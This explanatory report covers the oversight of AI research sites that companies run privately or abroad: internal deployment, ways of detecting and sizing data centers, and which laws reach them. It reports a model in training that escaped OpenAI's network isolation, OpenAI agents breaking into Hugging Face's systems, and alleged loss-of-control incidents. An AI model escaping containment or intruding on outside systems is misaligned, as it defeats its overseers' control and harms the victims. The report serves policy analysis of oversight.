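# Overseeing AI research sites that companies run in secret or abroad

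## What a remote AI research site is and what oversight of it needs

A remote AI research site is a place where a company develops or uses advanced AI out of public view, outside the country where it has its headquarters, or both. The country of the headquarters is called the home state, and the country where the site is located is called the host state. By this definition, a laboratory in San Francisco is remote if it works on a model that no one outside the company knows about, and so is a well-publicized data center on another continent. Regulators are interested in these sites because companies train frontier models (AI models among the most capable of their time) and put them to work there, often well before the public can use them.

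These sites are hard to oversee partly because current AI laws have gaps, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace to habits from product regulation. Duties in product regulation begin when something goes on the market, so they may never begin for a model that stays inside the company. If the chips that run the model are in another country, the regulator may also have no power over the site.

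### The parts of a site

A site has at least five parts, which can be in different countries. The chips supply compute, the capacity to train or run AI, which engineers count in operations (FLOP). Chips are the hardest part to move or hide because they need a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. The model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model wherever there are enough chips. The staff can work remotely from almost anywhere. The legal owner is often a subsidiary under the host state's company law. The operator is the company that runs the data center, and it may be a different company from the one that develops AI there.

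Engineers in one country can start a training run on chips in a second country, for a subsidiary whose parent company is in a third. An inspector who enters the data center will find servers and technicians who can tell her how much power the servers use. The people who know what the model can do are elsewhere, and a copy of the weights may be too.

### Four kinds of site

Sites differ in who holds these parts, and so in whom an overseer has to deal with:

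- A closed laboratory at home. Company, staff and chips are all under one country's law, and the main obstacle is that the company tells outsiders little.
- A company's own site abroad. The company owns the building and the chips, usually through a local subsidiary, and decides who enters. The home state has power over the parent company but none over the premises.
- Capacity rented abroad. The chips belong to an operator, which has contracts, invoices and power records but may know very little about what its customer runs. When the contract ends the customer can leave and take the weights along.
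- A site shared with a host state. The host government owns part of it, pays for part of it, or reserves some of the compute for itself. A foreign overseer would normally ask that government for help, and here it has a stake in the answer.

One company can use several of these at once, for instance by training a model on rented chips abroad and running it in a closed laboratory at home.

### Three sources of opacity

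Outsiders may be unable to see into a site for any of three reasons, and each can occur without the other two. People tend to speak of all three as one kind of secrecy.

Commercial secrecy is the most familiar kind. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret, and the law protects it as long as its owner guards it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. The company was in California, under American law, and the model was a commercial product, not a state secret. It stayed out of public view almost entirely because OpenAI did not disclose it.

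A regulator may have no authority over a site in another country, even if the site operates openly. CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border, publishes its results, but an American safety regulator has no power to send inspectors there. AI laws have similar limits. Kwon and Casper list the geographic scope of New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, as one of its gaps.

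Security classification is a government's decision to let only people with clearance know about certain work. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did most of its work in the United States for the American government and had no product to protect from competitors. The American public learned of it in August 1945, after the United States bombed Hiroshima.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A promise of confidentiality may satisfy a company that fears for its trade secrets, though inspection would still conflict somewhat with secrecy. But such a promise gives an inspector no authority in another country and does not replace a security clearance.

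### Internal deployment and the months before release

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that some models are later released to the public, while others are only ever used inside the company. OpenAI's November 2026 policy statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, similarly treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards.

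The gap between first use and release varies a good deal. Besides GPT-4, Stix and colleagues cite OpenAI's Voice Engine, which the company finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024. They also cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. They admit that public evidence is thin. Pistillo adds newer cases from the companies' own documentation. Anthropic, for example, gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while the model was in late-stage training.

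When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that it did not plan to release for months, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Anyone who judged the company's mathematical ability by GPT-5 would have underestimated it.

A year later the pace was faster. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it had solved a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. It credited an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its new flagship. Training of the internal model had begun on 28 August. By early September OpenAI had groups of AI agents working on several open problems, with around 10,000 running at once in the group that solved this one. They reached the result about 88 hours after the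 first agents started, and during the effort OpenAI replaced the model with a further-trained version. CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* describes the model as unreleased, and outsiders learned of it because OpenAI chose to announce it. So a company can use a model for serious research within days of starting to train it, before there is a finished model to register or test.

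AI companies may now never release some of their models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026), a Brazilian report on the same story, employees said that the unreleased models surpass every released one in mathematics, science and AI research, that they are harder to control in internal tests, and that some may never reach the public. Neither company has announced a policy of withholding models from its next generation. But OpenAI had already held back one model in September, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026). It released two others, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November.

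Companies also have a commercial motive to keep such models internal, since a company whose model speeds up its research has little reason to sell that advantage to competitors. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer about what companies would do. Half of them expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and 20% expected public release. One participant described a middle course, in which a company keeps its large model and sells cheaper ones trained to imitate it (distillation). The sample is small, but the middle course matters because customers would see a steady flow of new products without ever using the model behind them.

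Whether any of this is a public concern depends on what companies' internal models do. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that internal models may be able to change code or launch training runs. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues could only conjecture about what these models had access to, because there was no public evidence. OpenAI has since provided some. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November statement, OpenAI's employees can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, and the company accepts that this raises the risk.

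### The case for closed and distant sites

None of this makes a remote site suspect in itself. The most obvious reason to build abroad is to get electricity that is cheaper or available sooner. A site that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, so each US cent off the price of a kilowatt-hour saves about $8.8 million a year. That saving is modest compared with the price of the chips, and getting a grid connection two years sooner is probably worth more.

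The risk of theft is a better argument for closed sites. An article in AI Frontiers puts the cost of training a frontier model at close to $1 billion, so stealing the finished weights would be far cheaper for a foreign intelligence service, and a copy from before release would be worth even more. The article cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level one is enough to stop amateur hackers, and level five is meant to stop the most capable attackers in the world. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level two. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Stronger protection is expensive, and networks with no outside connection slow the work down, so it may well make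 sense to keep the most valuable models at a few heavily secured sites. This is hardly a reason to put those sites abroad, though, since keeping a copy of the weights in a second country gives thieves another target.

A site can also be isolated for safety. The best-known proposal comes from Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies and a small shareholder in Anthropic. In the Financial Times essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth (2023) described a thought experiment called "The Island". He uses "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent system that learns and develops on its own. Experts could build it only in a highly secure, air-gapped facility (one with no outside network connection), and all other attempts would be illegal. Companies could sell a system "off-island" only once it was provably safe. Hogarth's precedent is CERN, where an intergovernmental organisation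 runs the research on a non-profit basis.

The proposal's obvious weak point is deciding when a system can leave. Hogarth himself calls alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, essentially unsolved, so it is unclear how anyone would prove a system safe enough. Isolation can also fail. IT之家 reports that on 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses, got around the company's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A true air gap would have had no such setting to exploit, so the incident is stronger evidence against software isolation than against Hogarth's island. It still suggests that someone should check a company's claim that a site is isolated.

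A company's private site also lacks the public control and the ban on rivals that accompany isolation on Hogarth's island, and this difference matters more than how the site is networked. Even if a company air-gaps its own site, its competitors carry on as before.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer, whether a regulator or an outside examiner with a mandate, needs to know that the site exists, what the company does there, what it has found, what has gone wrong, and how to stop the work.

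Overseers first need to establish that a site exists, because the usual signals are missing. A model used only internally doesn't produce the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that a product on the market does. Kwon and Casper call the result circular, because regulators need information to begin that only oversight could compel. For example, a bill in the US Congress would let officials demand code and weights, but they would already have to know which company to ask.

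To understand what the company does at the site, overseers need to know which models it trains there, with how much compute, for what tasks and with what access to other systems. This information quickly goes out of date. The Navier–Stokes effort was over within a week, so a quarterly report could at best have described it afterwards. Kwon and Casper note that government inspectors at American nuclear plants work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

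The company's findings are mainly its test results, and their timing matters as much as their content. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (2025), a survey of AI companies by a non-profit that works on AI risks, one company said that outsiders had finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. Another said that the external tests for scheming and cyber-offense had been completed beforehand. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work from within, and one of them, Apollo Research, will see some unreleased models.

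Failures are harder to learn about than results, because a company has strong reasons to keep them quiet and may be the only witness. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, there was a victim outside OpenAI. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general has since alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. But an overseer who waits for outside victims to complain will miss any failure that stays within the site.

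Finally, oversight needs a way to stop the work. IT之家 reports that OpenAI says it can now halt further model output from its research work within 35 seconds of a stop order, using a control built into the systems that run the models. For a site abroad, the difficult questions are who holds that control and whose orders that person must obey. A halt also doesn't affect copies of the weights elsewhere. But a host state can stop a site without knowing what runs there, by cutting the power to the building.

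### An invented case

In this hypothetical example, a company has its headquarters in California and revenue of more than $500 million a year. Its Malaysian subsidiary has a 100-megawatt site in Malaysia, where the company trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company then uses the model only for its own research, with no customers and no announcement. The revenue and operations figures are thresholds in California's law on frontier AI.

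In this invented case, the United States is the home state and Malaysia is the host state. The company owns the site, and outsiders can't easily see what happens there because of commercial secrecy and foreign jurisdiction, though nothing is classified. The company may have good reasons for this arrangement, such as the price of power. An official in California who wants to know what the company is working on starts with none of the five things an overseer needs. An official in Malaysia probably starts with one, because someone had to connect 100 megawatts to the grid, but the connection papers describe a data center and contain nothing about the model.

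## Finding a site and estimating what it can do

An official looking for a remote site usually starts with public documents, which cost little and require nobody's cooperation. Power records, images, sales records and insiders tend to come later, because using them costs money or requires someone to share what they know. All of these sources can mislead, so investigators compare several before trusting a figure.

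### Company filings and planning records

Companies need permits to build data centers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group uses the permit files to map large AI data centers. Most data centers have diesel backup generators, which normally require an air quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the power of each. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site at peak load, so their total power gives a first estimate of the site's size. Some files also contain blueprints, the address and the owner's name.

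This estimate is too low if the company has installed less backup power than the site draws, which is increasingly common at the largest sites. Companies also change their plans after getting a permit. Microsoft, for example, paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025. Local governments differ in how much they publish, particularly between countries, so a search that works in Texas may find nothing elsewhere.

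Company announcements are less reliable than permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with satellite images of its construction. In April 2025 the builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it also moved the opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase. A company that wants to keep a site secret won't announce it, so announcements help mostly with sites that nobody is hiding.

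### Power contracts

A large site needs a grid connection or its own power plant. Utilities therefore know about most large sites and sometimes publish what they know. In May 2025 the utility in Memphis, Tennessee, said that xAI's Colossus site was receiving 150 megawatts and that the company had asked for 150 more. In most places a foreign official would have to ask the utility or the host government for such figures.

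Power records show how much electricity a customer uses but not what for. Unlike an office or a shop, a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do bitcoin mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU*, the same paper, cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of 10 megawatts or more worldwide (a 70% confidence interval, and probably an undercount), so an official could still check the candidates of that size one by one. But a 0.1-megawatt data center is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

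A site that generates its own electricity may have no utility record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government might be able to power a large site covertly. A company is more likely to use gas turbines, which are easy to see from above. Photographs from a chartered flight over xAI's Colossus site showed 35 turbines, when the company had been offered permits for only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

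### Satellite and thermal images

Epoch AI's analysts distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse by the cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation around it. They usually know roughly where to look. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images a poor way to find sites from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic.

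Images are better for estimating the size of a known site. The chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so analysts can estimate a site's power from the capacity of its cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. Its analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The errors are much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At Fairwater, they first mistook the air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centers have no obvious outside fans, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

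Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellites can find at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and researchers measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents".) A 10-megawatt data center needs cooling units that look too large for its small footprint, while the coolers on a 1-megawatt one look like those of a hospital or a supermarket. The limit comes from a single test of an image classifier, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. The test included only four smaller ones, between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could well be lower.

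Ordinary images show little change once a site is finished, and clouds can block them for long periods in rainy regions. Thermal images can show whether equipment is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that a 50-megawatt building at the Vineland data center campus was not operating, although its reported start date was October 2025. SynMax sells this kind of analysis, so an independent check would be useful. The satellite company SatVu (2025) makes a similar claim about an image showing heat from individual parts of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, but heat alone does not distinguish mining from AI training.

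### Chip sales records

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so their sales records cover most of the world's supply. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners. Customs declarations and export licences can show the destination country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking suppliers of other data center equipment too, since a large site needs many specialized parts besides chips.

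Sales records are much better at showing who owns chips than where they are. In the same count, Epoch AI's map located only 15% of the chips at particular sites, compared with the 78% that had a known owner. A company can also move its chips after delivery, resell them or rent them out. The dates when chips go into use are also approximate, because Epoch AI assumes that each chip goes into use one quarter after its sale.

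### Insiders

People who work at a site, or on the models there, are the only source in this list that can describe the research itself. A large site needs staff. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Many common faults in such clusters need someone to replug or clean a part by hand.

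But the technicians on site may not know what the model can do, and small sites employ fewer people who could talk. An insider can be mistaken or have a grudge, and the error rate of such reports is hard to estimate. The reports may be most useful for helping officials decide which building to look at and what to ask about it. How many people come forward depends a good deal on how well the law protects them.

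### What the public maps cover

Epoch AI combines most of these sources in a free database of AI data centers. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest by both power and computing capacity. It draws 1,246 megawatts and has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. The next four are also in the United States. Epoch AI is extending its coverage abroad and published a report on Huawei's Horinger data center in China in November 2026.

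OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers about 3.5 square kilometers by Epoch AI's measurements, and a site that large is hard to miss. But Epoch AI estimates that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total exactly. The missing capacity isn't necessarily secret, since Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first and acknowledges that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. An official can use the database to look up a known, very large site, but a site's absence from it means very little.

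### How large a hidden site could be

Most published estimates concern how much a government could hide from other governments under an AI treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size at which each detection method stops working. They conclude that outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Sales records give a higher upper limit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but around a million of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner, and a hidden site could then hold at most that million.

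The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before a US-Chinese agreement. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the group's estimate that such an effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for detection. Colossus 2 has about that much compute today, but the scenario is set in the late 2020s, when the world would have far more chips, and the hidden ones wouldn't have to be in one place.

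Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, presents the same work in terms of what could be found, and says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would still be a large number of chips. The project's researchers say they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

None of these figures applies directly to a company. A government can order its own utility to keep quiet and can turn inspectors away, but a company can do neither unless the host state helps. A company also has lenders, builders and suppliers who know about the site. Unusual hiding places are probably a distraction too. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater data centers are a less likely way to evade an agreement than underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings. When a foreign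 regulator doesn't know about a company's site, the more likely explanation is that the people who do know have no reason to tell it. In that case, sharing records between countries would probably help more than better satellites.

### Why a building doesn't show what runs in it

An official who has found the building and has a good estimate of its power may still not know what its chips are being used for. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run experiments for the company's researchers, and these uses look much alike from outside. Epoch AI says that AI companies rent capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon under arrangements that are often secret, so even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who is using it.

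The scale of a company's computing can make some explanations for it implausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations. An official could reasonably ask for more detail. But serving customers is an ordinary explanation for a 100-megawatt site, and no image will disprove it.

Research spread over several sites is even harder to detect. Ten 10-megawatt sites use as much power as one 100-megawatt site, but each is near the limit of what satellites can reliably find, and no single utility would necessarily notice the total. If the sites are rented, the chip records list the operators rather than the company. Much research is also easy to split up, because hundreds of separate experiments can run in different cities without exchanging data, although a single large training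 run needs fast connections between its chips.

Spreading work across sites has drawbacks. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that favors a halt to the most dangerous AI work, considers the extreme case of a training run split among tens of thousands of tiny sites to stay below a treaty's reporting limit. Technicians would have to visit every site, and an inspector who found one might trace its connections to the others. These drawbacks are small for a company that rents space in five commercial data centers.

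### The invented case: from megawatts to training time

In this invented case, the California company's Malaysian site has 100 megawatts, ten times the size at which satellites become reliable. Analysts can recognize such buildings in Malaysia. The Federation of American Scientists uses a data center in Iskandar Puteri, in the south of the country, as an example of visible cooling towers. Assume that an official has found the site and wants to know how soon it could complete 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. The calculation has two steps:

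- number of chips = power ÷ power per chip
- training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

At 1.4 kilowatts per H100-class chip, 100 megawatts supports about 71,000 chips. If each has a theoretical peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that in practice (its utilization), the site performs about 2.8 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, it reaches 10^26 operations in roughly 41 days.

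The first input to check is the power per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kilowatt, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* about 1.3, and Teague and colleagues about 1.5. Whether the 100 megawatts includes cooling matters more. Epoch AI adds 14% to the servers' power for other computing equipment, then multiplies by 1.2 to 1.4 to get the power of the whole facility. Starting from 1.3 kilowatts, this gives about 1.5 kilowatts per chip without cooling and 1.8 to 2.1 with it. So 1.4 kilowatts is reasonable if 100 megawatts reach the computers, but too low if 100 megawatts is the size of the grid connection.

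The figure of 989 trillion operations per second is the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, and MIRI's figures imply almost the same value. But Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast. Newer chips also do more work per watt. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 come to about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The 40% is an assumption, and outsiders cannot measure the actual value.

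| Assumption changed | Chips | Days to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| None (1.4 kW, 16-bit, 40% utilization) | 71,000 | 41 |
| 1 kW per chip | 100,000 | 29 |
| 1.5 kW per chip | 67,000 | 44 |
| 100 MW includes cooling (2.1 kW per chip) | 48,000 | 61 |
| 30% utilization | 71,000 | 55 |
| 50% utilization | 71,000 | 33 |
| 8-bit numbers | 71,000 | 20 |
| 8-bit numbers and chips like those at Colossus 2 | 118,000 H100-equivalents | 12 |

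The estimated time for the run varies by a factor of five, and the kind of chip and number format matter most. An error of a factor of 1.4 in the power estimate alone could shift the 41-day estimate to anywhere between 29 and 57 days. All of these times assume that the company uses every chip for the run. If it gives half of them to other research, the run takes twice as long.

The official can still conclude that this hypothetical site could pass the threshold within a few months, but not that it has. A 10-megawatt site would need about 410 days on the original assumptions, or about four months with the newest chips and 8-bit numbers. So a company could cross California's threshold at a site that satellites might well miss.

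## Working out whose law reaches the site

An official who knows that a site could train a model above a legal threshold still has to find out whether that threshold applies there. Several countries may have a claim. One may have authority over the building, another over the company that owns it, and a third over the people who use its results. Some of these claims are hard to enforce, and some countries with a good claim have no AI law to apply.

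### Grounds for a claim

The most widely accepted basis for jurisdiction is territory. A state can regulate what happens within its borders, so the host state can license a data center, inspect it and cut off its power without asking anyone abroad. Territory also gives other states authority over engineers who work on the model from offices within those states.

A home state usually bases its jurisdiction on nationality. It can regulate its citizens and companies even when they act abroad, as the United States does when it taxes Americans who live in other countries. A company normally has the nationality of the place where it is incorporated, so a subsidiary incorporated in the host state is legally a company of that state. The home state can still give orders to the parent, which can then instruct the subsidiary.

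A state can also claim authority over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. American courts have used this ground against foreign cartels since 1945, when an appeals court applied US antitrust law to an agreement among foreign aluminum producers. This ground is weak for overseeing research, because a model that has never left the laboratory may have had no effects anywhere else. If the model breaks into computers in another country, that country can claim authority, but only after the harm has happened.

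States base most product regulation on sale into their market. This works well against foreign companies that want customers, but not against a company that uses its model only internally and so has nothing to sell. Finally, a state can attach conditions to the goods it exports and claim continuing authority over them abroad, as the United States does with advanced AI chips. This basis could cover a site with no American owner, although other countries often dispute such claims.

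### Making rules and enforcing them

A state's right to make rules for conduct abroad doesn't include a right to enforce them there. In the classic case, the French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish ship in 1926, killing eight people on the Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after he landed in Constantinople. France objected, and in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey, but it also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A regulator can therefore write rules for a foreign data center but can't send inspectors there without the host country's permission.

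Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, make a similar distinction for data centers. They argue that whether a legal claim leads to actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

A home state can often get information without going abroad. In 2013, US prosecutors served a warrant on Microsoft for emails it stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant didn't extend to Ireland, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2016. In 2018, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data in their control wherever they store it. The act is for criminal investigations, so an AI regulator would need its own power to demand data. The regulator could then obtain anything the company can send home, including logs, test results and model weights, but it couldn't use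 that power to establish whether the logs are complete or who has access to the building.

The host state may also forbid the transfer. China's Data Security Law, for example, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without government approval. A company subject to both countries' laws may have to break one country's law, and it will probably obey the government that can harm it more.

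Some laws try to solve the enforcement problem by requiring foreign companies to have a local contact whom officials can deal with. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose AI model on the market there. A company that places nothing on the market may not need to appoint anyone.

### Who operates data centers outside the United States

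Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far a government's authority could extend through an operator's nationality. They asked how often a data center outside the United States is run by an operator from another country, since that country could claim authority over the operator.

In mid-2024 the researchers searched for data center projects in 193 countries. For each country, they put the same question to Perplexity, an AI search tool, and checked the sources by hand. If Perplexity found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. The resulting dataset covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it. Because few projects disclose their number of chips, the dataset uses investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

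| Operator | All projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half of the investment, because they tend to run the expensive ones. Richardson and colleagues combine this with an estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States:

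- US share = 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = about 76%

On this estimate, the US government could claim some authority over about three quarters of the world's computing capacity, either because the data centers are on US territory or because US companies operate them. The figure for AI data centers is 80%. Both figures are rough. The 54% comes from a count of very large data centers of all kinds, not of AI chips, and the dataset probably misses a good deal of Chinese investment.

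The biggest gap in the data is that 53% of projects have no identified operator, partly because the dataset includes planned projects that may not have chosen one. The calculation assumes none of them has a US operator. Where the operator is known, US companies account for about 75% of the investment. If they also ran 75% of the rest, the total would be around 88% instead of 76%. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before many of today's largest projects, so the proportions may have changed a lot.

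The study best supports the narrower point that a government paying for a data center on its own soil may still have to share authority over it with the operator's home state. If the operator is American, the United States has a claim on that company, but the company may know little about its customer's research.

### The EU AI Act and a site outside Europe

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 2*, a company can come within the law in three main ways:

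- It places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, or puts an AI system into service in the EU. The company itself can be anywhere.
- It uses an AI system and is based or located in the EU.
- It is outside the EU, but people use the output of its AI system in the EU.

None of these depends on where the chips are. The law still applies to a European company that rents servers in Asia, and to an American company with a site in Asia if the site's output goes to Europe.

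Lawyers disagree more about internal deployment. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the law applies, but finds good arguments that it often does. The law defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". An American company that gives its Paris staff access to an internal research system arguably does this. The staff might also count as users located in the EU. The law might also apply if the system stays abroad but the company sends its research results to European colleagues who use them. The EU's claim might then depend on a single internal email that no official would see. A company that keeps its staff, its users and the output outside Europe would avoid all three grounds.

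It is also harder to tell whether the AI Act covers frontier models, because the Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. A model becomes part of a system when a company adds the software and tools that let people use it. Article 2(1)(a), the clause on companies that develop AI, covers a system once the company places it on the market or puts it into service, but a model only once the company places it on the market. A company could therefore argue that the rules for models never apply to a model it uses only internally.

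Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the act, weakens this argument. Under it, a model counts as being on the market if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo thinks this covers most internal use of frontier models, because a model isn't much use to researchers without tools and access to other software. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American thresholds.

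Pistillo also considers a broader reading, in which any use inside a business counts as placing a model on the market. This would settle the matter, but it would leave almost no difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service. A better argument is that the law would otherwise cover weaker internal systems but leave out the most capable models, which would be odd. Neither argument is conclusive. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

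### The research exemptions

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company places an AI system or model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A training run is therefore probably outside the act until the company starts to use the model, although Pistillo notes that nobody has settled which activities the exemption covers. If a company uses snapshots of a model while still training it, it is hard to determine when the exemption ends.

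Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion can still apply once the model is in use, unlike the one in Article 2(8). If it covered AI research at a private company, it would exempt most of what a remote site does.

Pistillo argues that the exemption is narrow, partly because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. Pistillo compares it with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which also distinguishes scientific research from product research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can involve full-scale production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model trained to study deception, but not a model that makes chips run more efficiently for the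 next training run. Kwon and Casper likewise conclude that using AI to speed up commercial model development should fall outside the exemption.

The comparison with chemicals has limits. Research on a very large scale can still be scientific, as it is at CERN's particle accelerator, and the EU's data protection law counts some privately funded and applied research as scientific without limiting its size. Purpose is also hard to judge, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in a product two years later.

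The word "sole" is probably the stronger restriction. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem was scientific by any ordinary standard, but the company used a general model that could do many other things. On Pistillo's reading, such a model would not qualify. Pistillo leaves open whether a company could qualify by building a special research system around a general model.

The EU AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that shares a site with a host government's armed forces could benefit from this exclusion, but only for systems with no civilian use.

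### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical rules on companies' internal use of AI models. Kwon and Casper explain that both require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal models and to send summaries to the state. Both also require a review before a company uses a frontier model "extensively" internally, but neither defines "extensively".

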